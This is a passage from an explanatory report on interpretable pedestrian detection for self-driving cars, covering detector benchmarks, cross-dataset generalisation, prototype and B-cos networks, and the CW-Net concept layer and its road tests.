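|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viola-Jones | Differences in brightness | INRIA | 95% | Dollár and colleagues |
| HOG | Edge directions, linear classifier | INRIA | 68% | Dollár and colleagues |
| ChnFtrs | Edges and colour, boosted trees | INRIA | 56% | Dollár and colleagues |
| SquaresChnFtrs | The same, with better-chosen regions | INRIA | 50% | Benenson and colleagues |
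| SquaresChnFtrs | Unchanged | Caltech | 35% | Benenson and colleagues |
| Katamari | Adds filters, motion and pairs of people | Caltech | 22% | Benenson and colleagues |
| Checkerboards | Edges and colour through 61 filters | Caltech | 18.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| RotatedFilters + VGG | Filtered edges and colour, then a convolutional network | Caltech, partly relabelled | 14.2% | Zhang and colleagues |

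The middle rows, from *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (Benenson, Omran and colleagues, 2014), show how much the training images matter. Switching the same detector from INRIA, a small, varied collection of photographs, to Caltech's own training images cut its miss rate by 15 percentage points, more than the step from HOG to ChnFtrs did. The gap between HOG's 68% and the network's 14.2% therefore reflects differences in training data as well as methods.

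The boosted detectors in the middle of the table start from ten versions of the image, called channels: six for edge directions, one for edge strength and three for colour. A small decision tree compares the total in some region of a channel with a threshold, makes a second comparison that depends on the result, and adds a vote for or against "pedestrian". Training builds the trees one after another, giving more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong. SquaresChnFtrs has 2,048 trees with three thresholds each, or 6,144 in total.

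A reviewer can follow any one of those trees, but following the combined effect of all 2,048 is much harder, as Lipton's warning about long lists of rules would suggest. Checkerboards goes further and passes every channel through 61 filters. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) describes these filters as less systematic than its own set of nine, and their function as less clear. Pedestrian detectors had already lost much of their readability by the time neural networks took over.

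Neural networks did not immediately outperform hand-designed detectors. In 2014, Benenson and colleagues found no clear evidence that networks learned better features for this task than people could design, at least from pedestrian images alone. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues used a boosted detector to propose boxes and a network to rescore them. On corrected labels, their best boosted detector had a miss rate of 12.9%. Rescoring with AlexNet raised it to 17.2%, while VGG, a stronger network, lowered it to 11.7%. Also adjusting the boxes and removing duplicates lowered VGG's rate to 10.0%, about three points below that of the hand-designed detector alone.

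### Where the gain came from

The main advantage of a network is that training shapes the features as well as the classifier. HOG follows a fixed procedure, so later steps can't recover any detail it discards, whereas a network can learn to keep whatever detail helps. Learning features takes a lot of images, which probably explains the disappointing early results. Zhang and colleagues used networks that had first learned to classify ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a large general collection, and only then trained on pedestrians. Benenson and colleagues had noted in 2014 that nobody had yet reported results on the benchmark with features pretrained this way.

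Context also helps a detector avoid false alarms. Zhang and colleagues sorted 402 false alarms and 148 missed pedestrians from the Checkerboards detector by hand. Most false alarms were on the background, mainly on vertical structures, leaves and traffic lights. In a narrow window, a section of pole can look like a standing body. A detector is more likely to reject the pole if its window covers the whole of it, and the deeper layers of a network cover larger areas. VGG sharply reduced these background errors, though it placed boxes slightly less accurately. However, a network that covers a wide area can also learn to treat a nearby lamp post as evidence of a pedestrian.

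A HOG template has one weight for each position and edge direction, so it works best on people in roughly the pose most common in its training images. Researchers tried to make it more flexible by letting parts such as legs move, but Benenson and colleagues found no clear evidence that movable parts were necessary, except perhaps for people who are partly hidden. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the Checkerboards detector scored cyclists and people seen from the side too low because it had trained on too few of them. A neural network can learn many different patterns for the same body, but only if its training data contains them, so it can have the same problem just as easily.

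The older detectors often missed people who appeared small in the image. When nothing blocked the view, ChnFtrs, one of these detectors, had a miss rate of 35% for people over 80 pixels tall and 77% for those between 30 and 80 pixels. A car travelling at 55 km/h is 1.5 seconds away from a person who appears 80 pixels tall, so it needs to detect people while they still appear small. Later networks combine layers that process the image at several scales. The survey *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) reports that most of the strongest methods did this.

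Zhang and colleagues also checked whether small pedestrians were hard to detect because they tended to be blurred or faint. They found no link between low contrast and low scores, and attributed the difficulty to the small number of pixels. This is roughly what one would expect from a detector designed to cancel out differences in contrast. The dusk pedestrian's distance would probably matter more to such a detector than the dark coat. A neural network learns its own response to contrast, so its engineers would have to test that response separately.

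None of these comparisons tested a readable design with the same data and preparation as the best networks. They show that networks overtook the readable detectors of the time, but they don't establish that accuracy requires giving up interpretability, a claim some researchers reject.

### How accurate detectors are now

According to the 2020 survey, the best detectors had little room left to improve on the Caltech test. Researchers had already introduced harder tests, including CityPersons, a set of 5,000 urban street images. *CityPersons* (2017) reports that all three detectors it tested did worse on these images than on Caltech's.

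Progress on CityPersons has been uneven. In the comparison by Feifel and colleagues, the miss rate under the reasonable setting fell from 11.0% for a 2019 network to 8.7% for F2DNet in 2022. That setting leaves out people with more than 35% of their body hidden, for whom the miss rate fell from 49.3% to 32.6%. In one example from Feifel and colleagues, the setting excludes someone standing directly in front of the car.

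EuroCity Persons, another street benchmark, shows a similar gap. Its best daytime entry has a miss rate of 4.2% under the reasonable setting and 21.6% for occluded people, according to Eurocity Persons' *Detection benchmark*. That entry dates from March 2020, and the benchmark no longer accepts submissions.

Detection is harder still in crowds. On CrowdHuman, which averages 23 people per image, *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) gives the state of the art as a log-average miss rate of 38.9%, from a network called RC-DETR. Small networks also miss many people. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) presents a detector with under four million parameters that finds 52.9% of the pedestrians in CityPersons, up from 51.3% for the network it modifies. These percentages are recall and can't be converted into log-average miss rates. But a car with limited computing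 power may have to run a detector more like DensePed-Lite than a benchmark winner.

A requirement should therefore name the benchmark, the group of pedestrians and the measure. F2DNet could meet a requirement of "under 10% missed" on clearly visible people but would fail it badly on hidden ones.

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues compared detectors with human experts, who marked pedestrians in single frames without seeing the rest of the video. At a detection rate of about 95%, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts. The gap has surely narrowed since, but a falling miss rate doesn't by itself establish how close a detector is to human performance.

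### Doing well on one dataset and badly on the next

A detector can also score well because it has adapted to one dataset. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) tested leading pedestrian detectors on datasets they had not been trained on. They did poorly, despite having done well on the dataset they were trained on, and a general-purpose object detector did much better. One suggested reason is that researchers had tuned details such as preset box shapes to the popular benchmarks.

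A follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection: Domain Generalization, CNNs, Transformers and Beyond* (2022), found the same pattern with Faster R-CNN, a general detector that beat most of the specialised networks on unfamiliar data. In one comparison, a version adapted to pedestrians transferred worse than the unadapted one.

Hand-designed detectors had trouble with new data as well. When Benenson and colleagues tested SquaresChnFtrs on Caltech, its miss rate was 35% after training on Caltech, 50% after training on INRIA and 61% after training on KITTI, a German driving dataset. But they found that the ranking of detectors stayed stable across datasets, so a benchmark recorded elsewhere could still help a buyer choose between them. The later studies cast doubt on this for specialised networks, where the detector with the best benchmark score may not be the best on another city's streets.

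In a November 2026 test reported in *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 0.88 on KITTI, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.45 on 350 street images from Lagos, Nigeria. A detector trained on CityPersons scored 0.74 on the same Lagos images. The two training sets differ in size, variety, cameras and labelling, so the test can't show which difference mattered. It does show that an assessor in Lagos would learn little from the KITTI score.

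Varied training data seems to be the best remedy so far. Benenson and colleagues found that INRIA, which has few but diverse pedestrians, was the best substitute when they couldn't train on the target dataset. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* likewise recommends training first on large, crowded and diverse collections from the web.

### What is in the car today

Many of the detectors in cars are convolutional networks, including the YOLO detector in SMIRK. Another design, the transformer, which RC-DETR uses, has matched and often surpassed convolutional networks at object detection.

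A typical image transformer cuts the picture into small patches, represents each as a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates every patch using information from the others. In simplified form, the update for patch i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ

where vⱼ holds information from patch j and aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that patch i gives it. The shares for each patch add up to 1. A convolution applies the same small kernel to every image, whereas a transformer recalculates these shares for each new image, and distant patches can influence each other in a single step. If a transformer cut SMIRK's 752-by-480 image into 16-pixel squares, it would have 47 × 30 = 1,410 patches and almost two million shares to calculate at each such step. An engineer could print them all, but would still have to work out what the information passing between the patches meant.

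*DINOv3* (2025) shows how far detectors have moved from readable features. Its detector has 100 million trainable parameters and sits on top of a seven-billion-parameter transformer, which stays fixed while the detector trains. It set a new record on COCO, a benchmark of everyday objects, and scored about as well on a version with six kinds of altered images. Like HOG-based detectors, it combines fixed features with a separately trained detector, but a person can write out how HOG computes its features on a page, while DINOv3's features depend on seven billion learned numbers. DINOv3 is a research system far larger than most detectors, so it indicates where the field is heading more than what cars run.

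Production systems differ in their inputs, outputs and layer types. In a design like Waymo's, which fuses several sensors, an explanation that marks camera pixels covers only part of the evidence, because a pedestrian in a dark coat may have shown up mainly in the lidar. End-to-end systems may output no pedestrian boxes, and some driving models also produce text. Before deciding what explanation to require, an assessor needs the manufacturer to state which sensors feed the network, what kinds of layers it uses and whether it outputs pedestrian detections.

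## Building an interpretable pedestrian detector

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case against trading interpretability for accuracy. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

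Engineers at the carmaker Opel have built pedestrian detectors along these lines. The detectors are fairly close to ordinary ones in accuracy, but a person can follow only their last few steps.

### Why an accurate interpretable model might exist

Much of Rudin's evidence comes from tabular data, not images. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predict about as well as COMPAS does. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and interpreting the results and correcting the data brought larger gains.

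Rudin's general argument starts from the fact that a finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. She theorizes that if this set of models is large and varied enough, it probably contains one simple enough to read, but she accepts that such a model may be hard to find.

It's less clear that the argument applies to pedestrian detection. Each column in a table means something, such as a person's age, but a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. She proposes to define it by how people explain what they see. A birdwatcher, for example, points to the head or the wing and says which species it resembles. If a network reached its answer through such comparisons, they would explain the answer, and the network wouldn't need a separate explanation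 that might be unfaithful. Her main example is a network she helped design.

### Recognising birds by their parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained this network, ProtoPNet, to identify 200 species of bird. An ordinary convolutional network first turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a list of a few hundred numbers at each. ProtoPNet then compares all 49 lists with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is a list of the same length that serves as a learned reference point. The similarity between a position and a prototype is

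similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

where d is the straight-line distance between the two lists and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The smaller the distance, the higher the similarity. For each prototype, the network keeps only the best match anywhere in the photograph. It multiplies these matches by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 for similarity to a prototypical head of that species and 4.392 for a prototypical wing.

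Training pulls the features of each bird towards the prototypes of its own species and away from the others. The software then replaces each prototype with the closest features from a training photograph of that species, so an engineer can look at the patch of the photograph that the prototype came from.

ProtoPNet's effect on accuracy depended on the underlying network. With VGG-19, it identified 78.0% of birds correctly, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary version. With ResNet-34, its accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 82.3%. The largest loss for any network was 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but left three sets of prototypes to examine.

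These results come from photographs that Chen and colleagues cropped to boxes drawn by people. On uncropped photographs, three individual ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%. A pedestrian detector has to find the boxes itself.

### A detector with four prototypes

Feifel, Bonarens and Köster adapted ProtoPNet to pedestrian detection in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They started from CSP, a detector that marks each pedestrian by a centre point and a height, and inserted prototypes between its features and its confidence scores.

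The detector first runs the image through ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and combines the outputs of three of its stages. The result is a grid, called the latent space, with one position for each 4 by 4 block of pixels. A CityPersons image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has 512 × 256 = 131,072 positions, each with 256 numbers between 0 and 1.

At each position, the detector measures the distance d to four prototypes and converts each distance into a similarity:

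s = log( (d + 1) / (d + 0.0001) )

A distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, and a distance of 9 gives 0.11. Distances in this space cannot exceed 16. The detector then normalises the four similarities using statistics from the training images, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and converts the total to a confidence between 0 and 1.

For the invented pedestrian at dusk, suppose the normalised similarities are 2.0, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.0, and the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. The products are 0.80, 0.10, −0.15 and −0.35, which add up to 0.40. The squeezing function then gives

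1 / (1 + e^(−0.40)) = 0.60

An engineer can check every step and see that the first prototype raised the score the most. A separate weighted sum of the same 256 numbers gives the pedestrian's height. The width is always 0.41 times the height, so a person 60 pixels tall gets a box about 25 pixels wide.

Training minimises a total of four error terms, each with its own weight λ:

total = λ₁ · cluster + λ₂ · separation + λ₃ · centre + λ₄ · scale

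The cluster term pulls the features at pedestrians' centres towards the prototypes, and the separation term pushes background features away from them. The centre and scale terms, which come from CSP, penalise wrong centre scores and wrong heights.

The design lacks two things that made ProtoPNet's explanations easy to understand. Its prototypes represent whole pedestrians, not parts such as heads or legs. Feifel and colleagues also don't describe a step that replaces each prototype with features from a real training image, so the prototypes have no corresponding pictures. An engineer could look up the training pedestrians nearest to the first prototype, but would have to guess what those pedestrians have in common.

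### What the prototypes do to accuracy

The table gives log-average miss rates on CityPersons. The usual test is the "reasonable" setting described earlier.

| Detector | Usual test | Heavily hidden people | Small people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP, full version | 11.00% | 49.30% | 16.00% |
| CSP without position offsets | 11.40% | 49.90% | 18.20% |
| CSP, simplified | 14.90% | 53.85% | 21.18% |
| One prototype | 14.72% | 52.31% | 19.82% |
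| Four prototypes | 13.78% | 49.18% | 20.68% |

Feifel and colleagues built the simplified CSP for a fair comparison. Like their own detector, it leaves out the position offsets and a training technique that averages the network's weights over time. Their detector with four prototypes had a miss rate 1.1 percentage points lower than this baseline. (Their text gives the baseline as 15.52%, which would make the improvement 1.7 points.) They report only one training run per design, so some of the difference could be chance.

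The simplifications affected the miss rate more than the prototypes did. The simplified CSP had a miss rate 3.5 percentage points higher than the version that lacked only the offsets. Adding prototypes to the full CSP might well have kept its miss rate near 11%, but the experiment doesn't include that combination. The researchers say they chose one and four prototypes arbitrarily, so a different number might do better.

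The results give Rudin's view some support. Making the last steps readable didn't reduce accuracy in a like-for-like comparison, but the readable detector missed more people than the best version of the original detector.

### Six requirements and their limits

Feifel and colleagues were less interested in accuracy than in giving safety engineers something to check. They borrowed a method from DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, which has engineers break a broad requirement into detailed ones and link each to the code that fulfils it. Their broad requirement is that the latent space of the detector shall be interpretable. They divide it into six:

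| Requirement | What is meant to fulfil it |
|---|---|
| The latent space has an explicit structure | The prototypes, as reference points |
| The features at a position describe a pedestrian's centre | Training that pulls those features towards the prototypes |
| Confidence scores come from an interpretable process | The distances to the prototypes |
| The threshold for accepting a detection comes from training statistics | The normalisation step |
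| The contributions of several prototypes combine linearly | The weighted sum |
| Heights come from the same features as the scores | The height calculation |

A traceability table then links every requirement to source code and to learned parts of the network. The prototypes appear under all six requirements. The normalisation, the weighted sum and the height calculation each appear under one.

An ordinary detector has no such links, because nobody can tell which of its weights fulfil which requirement. But a detector could meet most of these requirements and still miss half the pedestrians at dusk, since none of them sets a level of performance. Feifel and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusive safety argument still needs test cases and measures. A more useful requirement might be that a pedestrian's similarity to the nearest prototype must stay above a set value as long as the light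 is above a stated level.

The requirements also leave out most of the network. They cover 1,292 learned numbers: four prototypes of 256 numbers each, four weights, eight normalisation statistics and 256 weights for the height. ResNet-50, the feature extractor, has more than 20 million. Feifel and colleagues state that it remains non-interpretable, and argue that learned features are the reason to use a neural network at all. If the extractor had learned to treat lamp posts as evidence of people, the features of the dusk pedestrian would lie closer to a prototype, and the arithmetic after that point would look normal.

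Their evidence that the latent space is well organised consists of two plots. The first covers only 16 images and reduces the 256 dimensions to two, which can distort distances. It shows detected pedestrians gathered around the prototypes, background further out, and many errors in between. The second covers the validation images and shows the range of similarities for each group. Its caption describes detected pedestrians and background as well separated, but the text seems to say that the background lies closer to the prototypes. This is presumably a slip, since that arrangement would defeat the purpose of the design.

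Missed and detected pedestrians also overlap in the second plot, partly because a person can lie close to a prototype and still count as missed if the box is the wrong size. An engineer therefore can't predict whether a pedestrian will be missed from its distance to a prototype alone.

The design does help with missed pedestrians in one respect, because unlike the methods that Florez-Zela tested, it doesn't need a detection. An investigator who knows where the person stood can look up that position and measure its distance to each prototype. An ordinary CSP would also have a low score there, but the investigator couldn't break that score down by prototype.

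### Marking heads, arms and legs

The same team's *Leveraging Interpretability* (2021) replaces the unnamed prototypes with reference points for body parts. The detector produces a map of body parts by measuring how far the features at each position are from these points. A person can check this map against the image. In the dusk case, the map might show a head and torso but no legs, because dark trousers blend into the road.

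The box comes from a separate calculation that the researchers call non-interpretable, though they report competitive accuracy for it. The planner acts on the box, but the map doesn't show how the detector arrived at it. An empty map beside a high-confidence box could still be a useful warning that something is wrong.

Learning to mark body parts may also help a detector cope with unfamiliar images. In *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* (2023), Feifel, Bonarens and Köster trained a detector on computer-generated scenes, which are cheaper to produce and label than real ones. They found that learning to mark body parts in these scenes improved its detection of pedestrians in real images. This fits Rudin's view that interpretability can go along with better performance, although the benefit could come from the extra labels rather than from interpretability itself.

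Researchers can learn how body parts affect detection without an interpretable model. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* compared how often existing detectors, including CSP, found people with particular joints visible or hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average gap in detection rates was 21.1 percentage points for the lower body, 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A pedestrian behind a parked car is a typical hard case. Assessors can use these results to choose which pedestrians to include in a test, but the results don't show how the detectors use legs.

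Another option is to leave the detector unchanged and check its output. *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (2023) describes a method that crops each detected object and passes it to a second model, which detects concepts such as "arm" and "leg" and classifies the object from them. If the detector labels an object as a person and the second model doesn't, the system flags a likely error. This could catch a lamp post labelled as a pedestrian, but not a missed pedestrian, because the second model receives only the objects the detector has found.

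Naming a concept doesn't guarantee that the network uses only that concept, either. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined models meant to identify birds through named features such as a red wing. Classifiers given the correct concept labels for each photograph identified only about 37% of the birds. Published concept models typically score above 70% on the same dataset, so they must use information that the concept labels don't contain. A score for "leg" in a pedestrian detector could likewise carry information about the pavement around it.

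### When similar features don't look alike

Readers of a prototype explanation assume that two patches with similar features also look similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* and found that patches that look different could have similar features, and that patches that look similar could have different features.

They first added imperceptible noise to bird photographs to change where ProtoPNet found its prototypes. In one case, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the photograph, but still named the right species. They tried this on 200 photographs for each of two networks and counted a success if the noise moved any of the five best-matching prototypes. They succeeded with 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93% for the other.

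A car is unlikely to meet such carefully designed noise by accident, but the second experiment is closer to what could go wrong in an ordinary driving dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of half the species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. The networks then identified 80% to 82% of test birds when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% when none were compressed. With compressed photographs, the explanations pointed to sensible parts of the bird and gave no sign that the network was relying on the compression.

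If a camera with a grainy sensor took most of the dusk images that contain pedestrians, and a better camera took most of the images of empty streets, a detector could learn to treat grain as a sign of a pedestrian. A prototype explanation might still highlight the person's coat, and a reviewer would probably accept the explanation.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried two ways to make prototypes more reliable. Compressing training photographs at random across all species raised accuracy on uncompressed photographs to between 76% and 78% and made the similarity scores steadier, though not completely stable. Training on deliberately disturbed images cut the success rate of the noise experiment to 34% and 27%, but also reduced accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points. They describe their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

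A later network, PIP-Net, trains its prototypes to respond alike to two altered versions of the same image. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) remain sceptical of prototype networks in general. In *Birds look like cars*, they showed that such a network could identify birds with 85% accuracy using pictures of cars as its prototypes. A prototype that looks suitable is therefore weak evidence that the network compares images as a person would.

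*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method for explaining ProtoPNet's prototypes. This may help a reader, but it gives an interpretable model a post-hoc explanation, which must itself be tested for faithfulness.

Feifel and colleagues report no comparable test of their pedestrian prototypes. A manufacturer that offers such a detector could run one fairly easily by compressing the same pedestrian images, adding sensor noise or darkening them slightly, then recording whether each person stays close to the same prototype.

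### Interpretable detectors since 2025

Most new work on prototypes still classifies pictures of single objects, rather than finding an unknown number of pedestrians in a street. For example, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, observe that prototypes in earlier networks often repeat one another, and propose a way to find more distinct parts. *OPAL* (2026), which also classifies single objects, uses five prototypes per class and shows them responding to different regions of an object.

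In *PIEDet*, Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026) build a detector from YOLOv8, which is in the same family as SMIRK's detector. They give each class one prototype at each of three image scales. The table gives average precision as a percentage, averaged across classes where there are several.

| Test images | YOLOv8 | PIEDet |
|---|---|---|
| Low light, all 12 classes | 64.4% | 69.1% |
| Low light, people only | 69.6% | 73.0% |
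| Real haze | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Artificial haze | 58.9% | 63.7% |
| Normal light | 62.3% | 66.3% |

PIEDet also runs slightly faster than YOLOv8. The real-haze test has only 433 images, so the small gain there is less certain, but there is no sign in the results that the prototypes reduce accuracy.

It's much less clear that the prototypes make the detector readable. PIEDet multiplies the features at each position by a prototype, adds a constant and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The last layer of an ordinary YOLO classifier does almost the same thing, with weights in place of prototypes. The main differences are that PIEDet normalises the prototypes, and that its training keeps them distinct and rewards high scores inside the labelled objects. The prototypes don't correspond to particular training images, and a separate branch of the network calculates the boxes.

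PIEDet's explanation is a map of where the features match a class. If two pedestrians are in view, they share one map, so an investigator can't tell which part of it belongs to which person. Xiang and colleagues compared these maps with heat maps from post-hoc methods by adding or removing the highlighted regions and measuring the effect on the detector. On the low-light images, the post-hoc method ODAM did better than PIEDet's maps on all four measures. An explanation taken directly from a model's computation can therefore be a worse guide to which pixels matter than a post-hoc one, because the features at one position depend on a large area of the image.

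B-cos networks try to make the whole computation readable, including the feature extractor. The weighted sum in an ordinary unit equals the length of its list of inputs x, times the length of its list of weights w, times the cosine of the angle θ between them. A B-cos unit, as *COMIX* (2025) sets out, raises the cosine to a power B:

output = ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ)

If B is 2, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces a quarter of the maximum output, where an ordinary unit would produce half. A unit responds strongly only to inputs that closely match its weights, which pushes training towards weights that resemble patterns in the images. For any one image, the network amounts to a single weighted sum of the pixel values, and an engineer can display the weights in that sum as a picture. These image-specific weights explain one score and don't give a rule for all pedestrians.

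Accuracy doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. *B-cosification* (2024) converts trained networks into B-cos networks, which often classify images better than B-cos networks trained from scratch. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) reports performance competitive with ordinary networks, but found that layers that skip pixels left misleading patterns in the explanations until the researchers modified the layers. Pedestrian detectors commonly contain such layers. There doesn't yet seem to be a B-cos pedestrian detector, so nobody knows how much accuracy it would lose or how useful its visual explanations would be when a pedestrian is 60 pixels tall in the image.

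*Object Centric Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) combines object detection with named concepts, but it doesn't help much here because the concepts come after detection. One module finds and crops the objects, and the concepts explain only what the system concludes from them. If that module misses a pedestrian, the concepts can't explain why.

### What a buyer can ask for today

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, lists a pedestrian detector tested on CityPersons among designs that are interpretable from the start. It notes that most such designs for perception work by structuring the latent space, and says that interpretable algorithms provide a clear causal link between input and output. In the Opel detector, that link is clear only from the 256 numbers at each position to the score and height. None of the pedestrian detectors described here lets a person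 follow the whole computation from pixels to box.

Rudin's stricter rule would therefore have little effect on pedestrian detectors at present. On the usual CityPersons test, the four-prototype detector has a miss rate of 13.78%, compared with 8.7% for F2DNet. A manufacturer could truthfully say that no interpretable model performs equally well, and missing more pedestrians to be able to read the last 1,292 numbers would be hard to defend.

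The weaker rule would be more useful. Adding prototypes changes only a small part of a detector, so a manufacturer could train its detector with and without them on the same images, several times each, and report the miss rates for both versions, including for hidden and distant people. If the two versions performed equally well, the buyer could choose the one with prototypes and ask for each missed pedestrian's distance to the prototypes. The buyer would still need to test the feature extractor from the outside, because the prototypes don't show which features it has learned to extract.

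## Adding a layer of named concepts to an existing driving network

A manufacturer can make the last step of a trained driving network interpretable without retraining the rest. Engineers freeze most of the network, replace the final layer with one that scores named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and compute the output from those scores alone. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built such a system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), and tested it in a real car.

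CW-Net explains the planner, not the pedestrian detector, which finishes running before CW-Net calculates any concepts. It's still relevant here because engineers could build a detector the same way and would run into the same problems.

### Choosing a path from concept scores

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) started with a planner that had learned from 80 hours of human driving. Its input is a description of the scene from the perception module, including the road users, the map and the route. One part of the network proposes several candidate paths. Another combines the scene with each path i to produce a list of numbers, zᵢ. A final layer turns zᵢ into a reward, which is higher the more the path resembles what a human driver would do. The car follows the path with the highest reward.

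CW-Net replaces that final layer with two new ones:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ)

rᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The first, C, is a concept classifier. The concepts are types of driving scenario, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and C gives each one a score, which a dashboard shows as a percentage. The second, R′, calculates the reward using only these scores.

Training changes only these two layers. C learns from labelled scenes which concepts apply, and R′ learns to match the original planner's choice of paths. The MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports a training set of 130 million scenes, each labelled with several concepts.

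Kenny and colleagues call the resulting explanation causally faithful. R′ takes only the concept scores as input, so two paths with identical scores must get identical rewards. By contrast, an engineer could delete a heat map and the car would drive exactly as before.

The guarantee covers only the choice between candidate paths. If every candidate involves braking, the car will brake whatever the concept scores are.

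### Good driving, imprecise concepts

Adding the new layers changed the original planner's results by less than 1% on every measure in nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates what happens after each of the car's decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account of the published work, also reports a difference of under 1%.

The concept classifier did much worse. On scenes it hadn't trained on, its average accuracy was 54%, its average recall (the share of true cases it finds) was 77%, and its average precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) was 23%. At these rates, if a concept applied to 100 scenes, the classifier would correctly mark 77 of them and wrongly mark about 258 others.

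MIT News describes the classifier as accurate in a wide range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's averages. *Nature* published a later version of the paper on 2 September 2026. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that that version's supplementary results also show errors in classifying concepts.

### Three tests with a safety driver

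In the preprint's road tests, an experienced safety driver supervised the car on a closed course or private lot. In the first test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them and re-engaged self-driving, the score fell and the car set off.

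The driver's new explanation was probably right, but this test used a variant of CW-Net that calculates concept scores alongside the decision instead of feeding them into it. Those scores are a post-hoc explanation in this report's sense, so the test can't support the claim of causal faithfulness.

In the second test, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the car stopped, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped at the same place, with almost the same pattern of speed and concept scores. The two runs differed by less than 2 on a measure where random events differed by more than 200 on average.

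Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause of the stop, but didn't establish that the planner had mistaken something for a stopped vehicle. A more direct test would be to hold the "approaching stopped vehicle" score at zero and see whether the car drove on. That would show whether the score caused the stop, though engineers would still have to find out what in the scene had raised it.

The most worrying result came from the third test, in which the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time but the "close to cyclist" score stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began engaging self-driving at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and the car's rule-based backup systems had overridden it.

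Nobody could have discovered this by watching the car. The display gave the driver a good reason to be careful, but the driver couldn't tell from it what was wrong, because the score would have been just as low if the detector had missed the cyclist or if the concept classifier couldn't recognise cyclists. Finding the missing inputs required a separate analysis.

The same limit applies to the hypothetical pedestrian at dusk. If the software discards the detection because of its low confidence, a pedestrian concept near 0% would correctly show that the planner wasn't taking the person into account, but it wouldn't show why the detector's confidence was only 0.60.

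### What the studies of people measured

Kenny and colleagues also recreated the three situations in an online study of 120 people. One group saw CW-Net's explanations, and a control group saw generic ones. Both groups then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken explanation. The average rating was 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the control group, a large difference compared with the spread of the ratings.

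This shows that people believed the display. In all three situations the driver had guessed wrong and the display pointed to something else, so anyone who trusted it would have given a lower rating. A convincing but false explanation might also have lowered the ratings.

The published version includes studies that come closer to what a safety driver needs. According to The Rundown, one tested whether nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts could anticipate what the car would do. Another, with 99 participants, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported better predictions, including during surprising events. The second study used recordings from public roads, made while a person was driving the car. Nobody has yet shown that CW-Net reduces crashes, according to The Rundown.

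According to The Rundown's summary of the researchers' project page, CW-Net is a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios and with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and a display in a production car would have to avoid distracting them. Delay and distraction matter a great deal in the dusk example, where a driver has about a second to react. CW-Net seems better suited to test engineers, who can stop the car, form a theory and run the test again.

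### A real cause with a misleading name

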